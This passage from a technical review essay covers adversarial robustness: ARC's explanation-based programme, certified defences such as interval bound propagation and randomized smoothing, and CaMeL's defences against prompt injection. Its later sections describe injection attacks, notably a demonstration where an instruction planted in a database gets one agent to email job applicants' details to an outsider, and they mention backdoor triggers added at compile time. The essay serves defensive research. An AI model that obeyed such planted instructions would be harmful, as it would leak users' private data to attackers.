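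The argument concludes that confidence about untested inputs has to come from knowing what makes a network fail. ARC (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, turns this into a rule, which is never to assume that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour somebody has. It illustrates the rule with arithmetic. Suppose someone wants to know whether whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and let $M$ be a set of $m$ numbers that the person has checked. There are two ways to estimate the average of $\lambda$:

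$$\text{by sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{by ARC's rule: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i\in M}\lambda(i).$$

Sampling extrapolates from the checked numbers to all the others. ARC's estimate starts from a mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of number to balance, so checking a number changes only that number's contribution to the estimate. If the reason is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, which ARC accepts. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure explains the failure and someone can find it.

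### Where the argument is weakest

The argument's weakest step is the last one, from the limits of testing to the need for an explanation. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) starts from the same limits but concludes that the field needs verification, meaning proofs about how a model behaves. ARC rejects that route because it considers proof "too strict of a standard to be feasible" (*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*). This judgement about feasibility doesn't show that only an explanation could work.

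Researchers could instead search better for weaknesses, and they can measure how good a search is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which tested a defence built by Fort and a colleague. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a harmful change nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. The attack found the planted weakness only 60% of the time, so its earlier failures were weak evidence that the defence worked. If an attack found every planted weakness and then failed on the real classifier, that would be much stronger evidence. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. The argument from untestable inputs is therefore much stronger for language models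 than for image classifiers.

So far, ARC's own results also favour searching. In small language models, a method inspired by ARC's ideas about explanation estimated the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling did, but no better than methods that search for inputs that produce those outputs. ARC notes, however, that such searches fail in some theoretical cases.

LeCun replied, using the example of steam engines, that people often control what they cannot yet explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Simon, Kunin and colleagues recall in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that aircraft builders first succeeded largely by trial and error, and that their success helped prompt the aerodynamic theory that later improved their designs. Adversarial training is an example from deep learning. Zhang and colleagues call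 it the notable exception among defences supported only by experiment, since attackers eventually broke all the others. But a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding it relies on new patients resembling earlier ones, whereas an attacker deliberately makes new inputs differ from those a defence has already handled.

Explanations have a similar weakness, because knowing one cause of failure does not rule out others. In the most widely accepted theory, networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns directly. An engineer who removed every non-robust feature would still have to deal with those examples. Researchers also test explanations on a limited number of networks,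 so believing an explanation requires some extrapolation too.

A more modest claim still holds, that an explanation gives engineers a reason to extrapolate and shows them what to change. Buckner (2020) gives an example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size of the operation that enlarges the image, and replaced that operation with one that resizes the image first. They did not need to collect spoiled pictures and train the network not to make them. But no adversary was trying to bring the patterns back, so the example shows that explanations can lead to good repairs, not that the repairs withstand an adversary.

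### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Salvatore and colleagues take the strongest position, that robustness "cannot be attained" until the range of images a network confidently assigns to a class has as few dimensions as the human concept. Later in the paper, they say that closing this gap "may be a necessary prerequisite". This weaker claim fits their evidence better, since much of it is a correlation across 18 networks.

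Even the stronger wording would not show that explanation has to come first. It means that a particular gap has to close, and engineers might close it without knowing that it exists. Nobody had trained any of those 18 networks to shrink these regions, yet the more robust ones had smaller regions, so ordinary methods of repair had evidently closed part of the gap already.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed the theory of non-robust features, say in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that correcting flaws such as overfitting, where a network learns accidents of its training data, will not remove the vulnerability, because networks also need to learn the right features. They add that they never meant to deny that such flaws cause some adversarial examples.

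Buckner, a philosopher, wants a theory of "artifacts", patterns that come from the way a network processes its input. Lens flare, for example, is an artifact of photography that helps to locate a light source but is not part of the scene. Buckner argues that until researchers know which of a network's inscrutable patterns are artifacts, they cannot tell which ones to remove and which to learn from. In the same paper, Buckner describes how repairs based on guesswork failed, but so did several explanations. Researchers first expected an adversarial example to fool only the network it was made for, but it also fooled others, often into giving the same wrong label. They blamed the networks' nonlinearity, then found that the networks were too linear.

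Simon and colleagues make the mildest version of this case. They expect theory to replace some trial and error and to give work on AI safety firmer foundations, but they don't say engineers must wait for it. Carlini shares the pessimism about repair, noting that some 9,000 papers in ten years have made very limited progress. He instead advises people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples.

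### The dispute over "squiggles"

Davis's essay is about the connection with alignment. Suppose an AI system learns from examples to recognise good outcomes, and a powerful search then looks for the outcome the system rates highest. The search plays the role of an attacker. If the system has learned something slightly different from what people meant, the search may find a terrible outcome that the system rates highly.

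The essay takes its title from a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. Yudkowsky expected networks to go on learning functions with "weird squiggles", special inputs on which they don't do what people intended. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". Christiano's best guess was that a network must be larger and train on more data to get every altered image right than to get most of them right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

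Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then attacked them by altering images by up to 30 in L2 distance (two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130). The attacks also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers had apparently become sensitive to some of the same things as human vision.

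This is good evidence that adversarial training can change what a network responds to, rather than just hiding the signal that attacks follow. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a network can share some of people's sensitivities and still have others that people don't. The best CIFAR-10 model still gets more than a quarter of images wrong under attack.

One commenter on the essay thought adversarial training was only "patching symptoms", and raised a problem that more computing power would not solve. Adversarial training assumes that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so the trainer knows the correct label for every altered image. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether a slightly altered plan is still a good plan. Asking people about each case would be slow, and people can be fooled too. This objection seems right, but it is about the lack of a specification more than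 the lack of an explanation, because even a complete account of why networks fail would not tell anyone which plans are good.

### What a theory has to explain

Much of this dispute is hard to judge because "explanation" can mean many things. A satisfactory theory of adversarial vulnerability would have to explain at least the following:

1. Tiny chosen changes do great harm, while random noise of the same size does little. The original experiments on handwritten digits showed this even with noise much larger than the chosen changes.

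2. Attacks transfer between models. They even transfer from neural networks to older systems whose features people designed by hand, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026). The theory should cover the exceptions too. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer, and new classifiers trained on them learned nothing useful about real images, which Engstrom and colleagues take as further evidence that attacks transfer by altering useful features.

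3. Adversarial training helps, at a cost. Besides lowering clean accuracy, it turns a model into a better source of attacks on others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports this from a study of 36 adversarially trained models.

4. Robustness carries over poorly from one perturbation set to another. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained under an L-infinity limit turned out to be fragile under an L2 limit.

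5. People resist the changes that fool ordinary networks, though not because they perceive nothing in common with them. Buckner describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at meaningless images made to fool networks. For most of the images, they guessed the network's label more often than chance would allow.

6. Similar failures occur in systems that do not classify images. KataGo's losses at Go are one case, and an account that applies only to pixels cannot explain them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, goes further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which describes all current machine-learning systems as vulnerable.

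7. The theory should predict numbers before anyone measures them. Salvatore and colleagues correctly predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional class regions, but a prediction of how much lower would have been a harder test.

8. A defence should follow from the theory and survive attacks designed against it. Fort's Ensemble Everything Everywhere drew partly on ideas about human vision, and attacks on it often produced changes that people could recognise, as they do with many robust models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

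Researchers already know most of these facts, so a theorist can build an account to fit them. Numerical predictions and a working defence are harder to produce with hindsight, so they are the best evidence that a theory has found a cause. Still, it is hard to explain all the known facts together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that earlier explanations give no mechanism inside the network for why attacks transfer, and propose that networks store more features than they have room for. Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the rival theories in 2026 and found no consensus.

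### Is a theory of deep learning attainable?

Simon and colleagues are confident that such a theory is possible, mainly because researchers can record every weight and gradient while a neural network trains and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Few other sciences allow this. One objection is that people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

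They can also point to theory that engineers already use. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is expensive to choose by trial and error on a large network. Theorists wrote it as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c,$$

where width is the number of units in a layer. They then worked out how the learning rate and other settings must change with width for a network to go on learning new features as its layers become infinitely wide. With those settings, the best $\eta_0$ for a small network is close to the best for a large one, so engineers can do the tuning cheaply. Simon and colleagues concede that the mathematics concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

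Success of this kind might do little for robustness. The theory they foresee would describe averages and other coarse statistics, and they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. Attackers exploit the details that averages leave out. None of their ten open problems is about adversarial robustness, although one is to explain why networks trained in different ways come to represent the world similarly, which might also explain why attacks transfer between networks.

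ARC's programme is aimed at rare failures, but it is much less advanced. One of its best results concerns a simple network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and estimates its average output on random inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\, f_\theta(x),$$

without running the network on any. The algorithm starts from the statistics of the inputs, calculates the statistics of the first layer's outputs, and continues through the network layer by layer. On average over randomly chosen weights, it needs less computation than sampling does. Trained weights are not random, though, and ARC admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to correct the estimate. The estimate also depends on a description of the inputs, which attackers are free to change. Training a model until the estimated failure rate is tiny would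 help, but as Fort's observation implies, a tiny rate can still leave an attacker plenty of failures to find.

AI's recent strength in mathematics partly answers the objection that theory progresses too slowly for engineers to wait for it. Some of what theorists lack is proofs of precise statements. In its estimate for prime factors, for example, ARC assumed that the values of $\lambda$ for different numbers are unrelated, which it described as unproven. A theorist who can state an assumption about neural networks as precisely may now get a proof with AI's help far sooner than people expected a few years ago.

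Few conjectures about robustness are precise enough. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the central word in its programme. It also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but says that nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined conjecture. Most of the facts listed above require experiments on real networks, because a proof can show what follows from assumptions but not whether trained networks satisfy them. AI may speed up the experiments too, but attackers can use the same tools.

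In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expected human experts to stay involved. That expectation already looks less likely to hold for well-posed mathematical problems. They also argued that people who oversee AI systems need a theory they can read. An AI system might produce a correct theory that is too complicated for anyone to follow. Engineers could still use it to build more robust networks and test the results, but they would have to trust the explanation without understanding it.

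## The case for guarantees instead of explanations

ARC's doubts about proof seem right for large networks trained in the ordinary way. But engineers can train networks that are easier to prove things about, or prove something about the software around a network. They don't need to know why networks in general are fragile to do either.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what an attack can miss. A PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change a small digit classifier's prediction on a picture of an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the picture as a two.

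A proof has to cover every permitted change at once, by showing that the correct label always keeps the highest score.

### Carrying a range through a network

The simplest way to get such a proof is interval bound propagation. Instead of feeding the network one image, the verifier feeds it a range for each pixel and works out a range for every unit in the next layer, then the next, up to the final scores. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. If the inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

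$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the same table with the minus signs removed.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. The layer has two units, which compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Their ranges have midpoints 1.1 and 0.1 and half-widths of 0.2, so the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and the difference between −0.1 and 0.3. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the second range becomes 0 to 0.3. If the right label wins by a margin equal to the first unit minus the second, minus 0.5, that margin is at least $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. Because this is positive, no permitted change can alter the answer.

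If the final constant were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give a lowest margin of −0.1, and the proof would fail even though the network would still be robust. The first unit reaches 0.9 only when $x_1$ is at its lowest, and the second reaches 0.3 only when $x_1$ is at its highest, so the two cannot happen together, and the true lowest margin is 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same pixels, and the error compounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states that the width of the ranges can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

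A more precise verifier keeps each unit as a formula in the original pixels and splits the problem into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit is active and the margin simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.7$, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the second unit is zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.7$, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds. But each unit that could be either active or zero can double the number of cases, and thirty such units could produce a billion.

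Gowal and colleagues kept the crude interval method and trained the network to suit it. During training, they computed the worst scores the intervals allowed, with the right label at its lowest and every other label at its highest, and penalised the network for errors on both these scores and the ordinary ones. They started with a permitted change to the input of zero and slowly raised it. Training produced weights that kept the intervals narrow, and computing the intervals took about as much computation as two ordinary runs through the network.

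Training with more precise bounds gives worse results, contrary to what one would expect. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding and cites work that attributes it to precise bounds making the loss harder to minimise. Researchers who want proofs therefore also rely on trial and error to find a training method, although the final proof does not depend on why the method worked.

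### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, whereas interval methods have to follow the calculation inside it. In the form given in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), it makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the network and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

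Suppose the network answers "cat" on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the share of "cat" answers may fall. Nobody knows where in the cloud the network answers "cat", so the proof assumes the arrangement that makes this share fall the most.

A shift makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. For a noisy image $z$, the likelihood changes by a factor of

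$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the shift. The images furthest behind become the rarest. In the worst arrangement, then, the network answers "cat" on everything behind some flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and on nothing in front of it.

This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. For the "cat" side to hold a share $p$ of the original cloud, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the image. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ towards the boundary, which leaves "cat" with a share of

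$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which means as long as the number inside the outer brackets is positive. The vote is therefore safe against every change with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. An attacker can reach 1.74 on CIFAR-10 by changing every number in the image by 8/255, so the certificate doesn't cover that attack, but it guarantees that changes of up to about 5/255 to every number won't alter the prediction. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, "cat" would need about 99.975% of the vote.

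Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "assumes nothing about" the network. They also proved that this limits the guarantee. For any change longer than the certified radius, some network would produce the same vote on the original image but fail on the changed one. A larger guarantee therefore requires more information about the network than that vote provides. An explanation of how trained networks behave might supply some, but the basic certificate doesn't require one.

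In practice $p$ is an estimate. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to get a lower bound on it, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Fewer copies give weaker guarantees. If all the copies agreed, the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be about 0.75 with 100 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000.

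The network also has to recognise objects through heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier that had 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and clean accuracy was 44%.

Noise of a different shape gives guarantees against a different kind of change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 77.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, computed on a Raspberry Pi, for changes whose sizes add up to at most 3.0 across the picture. Changing every number in the picture by 8/255 would add up to about 96, well over that limit.

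### Proved accuracy and tested accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the model's classification stays correct under every allowed perturbation. True robust accuracy lies between that figure and accuracy under attack.

An older verified model on RobustBench has 44.73% accuracy on clean images, 32.64% under attack and 32.24% proved. The last two figures are so close that little uncertainty remains about the model's robustness, but it gets most ordinary pictures wrong. Melis and colleagues have since done better by combining proof with repair. They trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's answers, even on attacked images, while keeping the student's interval bounds narrow. Their comparison also includes SortNet, whose specialised design limits how fast its outputs can change.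 The figures below are all for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older verified model | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Student (Melis and colleagues, 2026) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| Teacher, same design as the student | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

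The teacher is more accurate than the student under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images for the teacher, even when Melis and colleagues gave it 1,000 seconds per image. For the student, accuracy under attack and provable accuracy differ by less than one percentage point. The student's low score therefore comes from training it to be provable, which made it a worse classifier, and not from an overcautious verifier.

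Certified accuracy has also improved slowly. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% in 2018, and ordinary ReLU networks have gained less than four points in the nearly eight years since. Over the same period, adversarially trained networks have gained about thirty points in accuracy under attack.

Someone choosing a classifier for these pictures would probably still do better with the one that has the highest tested robust accuracy, even though it has no guarantee. Its true robust accuracy would have to be more than 33 points below its tested accuracy to fall below what SortNet guarantees, which looks unlikely given how well adversarial training has held up. A proof is more useful when a defence is of a new kind that few people have attacked, or when even a rare failure would be a disaster.

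Guarantees also reduce accuracy much less on easier problems. The student trained for changes of up to 2/255 has 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% proved accuracy. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, the figures are 98.85% and 93.98%, and the student is slightly more accurate under attack than its teacher.

### The largest certified networks

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit for verifiers at about ten million weights. On larger networks, they run out of time or produce ranges too wide to prove anything, so they can't handle any current language model. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single very wide layer whose weights take up about 4 GB before the verifier stores any of its own data. They reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors,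 but in a full case-by-case search the verifier's own variables took up most of the memory.

The field's annual contest now sets larger problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be proved cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the picture. Listing a problem does not mean anyone can solve it, and a proof about one pixel is far easier than a proof about all of them. The contest's transformers, small versions of the type of network used in language models, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

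Researchers have certified much larger networks by designing them for certification. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks of one and two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs. If such a network gives a score of 0.6 and its answer depends on whether the score is positive, no change to the input with an L2 length below 0.6 can alter the answer. The proof follows from the design, so it doesn't require a search through cases.

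On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, but only for changes with an L2 length of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for larger changes has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a length of 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing's noisy vote to reach 37% certified accuracy at that length on a sample of 500 images. Their guarantee has a small chance of error and needs many thousands of runs per image, while Hu and colleagues' guarantee is exact and needs one run. Smoothing also remains ahead at greater lengths. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a length of 1.5.

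The survey's limit of ten million parameters therefore applies to networks that nobody designed to be provable, so size alone does not rule out a certificate. For language models, a deeper difficulty than size is the lack of an agreed perturbation set, the range of prompts that a verifier would propagate through the network.

### CaMeL and a plan fixed in advance

Engineers can still guarantee some properties of the system around a language model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which does this for prompt injection. CaMeL extends Simon Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent's work between two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads anything an attacker might have written.

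Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. An attacker has hidden in the notes an instruction to send private files to an outside address.

In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It uses these to write a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Priya. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never receives, and passes them to a second, quarantined model, which summarises them and cannot use any tools. If the second model follows the hidden line, the worst it can do is return a bad summary, because the program contains no step that sends private files anywhere.

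A fixed plan is not enough when the attacker can change the data it uses. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever the notes name as chair, an attacker could put a false address in the notes and receive the summary without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the label. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter checks these labels against written policies before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

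Like the proof for randomized smoothing, this one doesn't depend on how the model works and assumes the worst about the model's behavior. Even if the quarantined model is as easy to fool as today's models, or easier, the attacker can't add a step to the program.

### What the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands out work to several others. On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. They describe the performance loss in earlier single-agent tests on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, as comparatively modest.

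Some of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. A fixed plan also works badly for some requests. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from the boss requires, the planning model cannot write out the steps without reading the email. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

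A guarantee is useful against attacks that a benchmark does not contain, so benchmark results can understate its benefit. In an AgentDojo variant with several agents, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without protection and 0.5% of the time with CaMeL on every agent. Attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded in 949 attempts, even without CaMeL, although the model completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that GPT-5.5 does not need CaMeL, because large-scale tests with adaptive attacks have broken every leading model.

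### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the two. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

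The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, with its planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its trusted user, planned accordingly and sent the email. The system as a whole therefore violated CaMeL's guarantee even though every agent satisfied it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that the gap exists in any system where agents can pass what they read to one another as instructions and at least one tool returns untrusted data. In such a system, some request will let that data change the plan. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their tests succeeded against multi-CaMeL. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points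 on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Even so, an attacker can influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice if a document lists it as approved, a forged document can trigger the payment. Labels and policies might prevent that, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies because the results would have depended on which ones they chose.

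Other successors enforce more of the rules outside the model. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts an agent in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers have mathematically proved correct. The agent can call only the functions its compartment has permission to use, whatever text it has read. In the AgentDojo tests, each task's permissions came from the benchmark's own reference solution, on the grounds that a careful author would grant the same ones. Real users rarely know in advance which functions a task will need. An agent with permission to send money can also send it to the wrong person unless another rule limits who may receive it.

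### What the written property leaves out

A proof covers only the property it states, and attackers can use changes outside it. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports an image classifier with 70.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with an L2 length of up to 36/255. Under attacks that can change every input value by up to 8/255, its accuracy is at most 21.0%. The two figures are consistent because those attacks can move an image more than twelve times the certified distance.

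The usual guarantee also doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. A certificate for a new image shows that small changes will not alter the answer, which may have been wrong from the start. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from their count only on a test set, where they know the labels. With randomized smoothing, an attacker may also be able to stop the system from answering. Cohen and colleagues' procedure declines to answer when the vote is close, and they note that a change within the certified radius can make it close. Frequently failing to answer could be a serious problem for a medical scanner or a self-driving car.

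A proof about the mathematical network also may not hold for the one that runs on a computer. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round at every step, so an image close to a boundary can get different answers from different software. In 2026, the organisers of the verification contest fixed the exact version of the software that checks counterexamples. This made the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it did not settle which answer is correct in borderline cases. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes how an attacker who controls the program that converts a network into runnable code can add a hidden trigger after someone has proved the original network clean.

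In some engineering problems, people can write down much of what they care about. The contest includes a network from Collins Aerospace that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Its estimate must stay stable under small sensor errors and move in the right direction as readings change. Other problems concern the limits on power lines and the error of a database index. The engineers want these properties themselves, whereas a limit on pixel changes is a proxy for something harder to define.

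CaMeL's guarantee is also precise, but it concerns where a plan comes from and which data its steps may use. CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted. If a user asks for something harmful and the planning model writes a program to do it, that program satisfies the guarantee as long as it breaks no written policy.

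## The case that no method can give full robustness

Attempts to repair models, explain their failures and prove their robustness have all left them vulnerable to some attacks so far. Some researchers suspect that part of this vulnerability is permanent, and they cite theorems in support. Each theorem assumes something about the data, the labels or the limits of computation, and most of the dispute is about whether those assumptions hold for real systems.

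### Classes that fill a high-dimensional space

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points in a large region lie close to its edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this fact in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* to derive a limit on how robust any classifier can be.

Their simplest case puts the data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. A classifier divides the surface among its labels, and at least one label covers no more than half of it. An attacker who can move a point a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surface succeeds whenever the point lies within $\varepsilon$ of some other label's territory. That territory covers at least half the sphere, and a classical result in geometry shows that widening it by even a small $\varepsilon$ makes it cover almost everything. The share of the class that stays safe is at most

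$$V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $V$ is the density of the class at its most crowded point, compared with an even spread over the sphere. Suppose two classes each fill half of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions evenly, so that $V=2$. Moves of 0.1 then leave fewer than one point in three million safe. The formula contains nothing about the network or its training, so improving either would not help.

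Images lie in a cube, because each pixel value is between 0 and 1. For changes with an L2 length of up to $\varepsilon$, the safe share of a class is at most

$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is again the density at the most crowded point. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, this comes to about $0.066\,U$. If a class filled half the cube evenly, at most 13% of it would be safe.

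The reply is that real images do not fill the cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually match, while a random point in the cube looks like static. Once $U$ is above about 15, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, and photographs are far more concentrated than that. At the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, it also rules nothing out, even for data spread perfectly evenly. Shafahi and colleagues found that a better proof would not help much there, because some regions nearly reach the bound.

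An empty bound does not show that images are safe. If photographs lie on a thin sheet inside the cube, one can thicken the sheet with a little random noise and then apply the theorem. But the experiments suggest that the number of dimensions matters less than the variety of the images. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width this way doubles every L2 distance, and they proved that it also doubles the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 pictures, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more fragile, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues ended by calling their title question "ill-posed". Every dataset has some limit on robustness, which depends on the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody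 knows what it is for photographs.

Their definition also counts a change as adversarial when it actually turns one object into another. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter definition, under which the classifier must be wrong about the changed input. Theorems that use the stricter definition assume the classifier makes a few ordinary mistakes, and show that most inputs lie near a misclassified one.

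Suppose the data follow a bell curve in every direction and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. However those errors are arranged, at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 standard deviations of a misclassified input. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input is about 55 standard deviations from the centre, so an attacker needs to move it by at most about 8% of that distance to cause an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to about 7.1 standard deviations.

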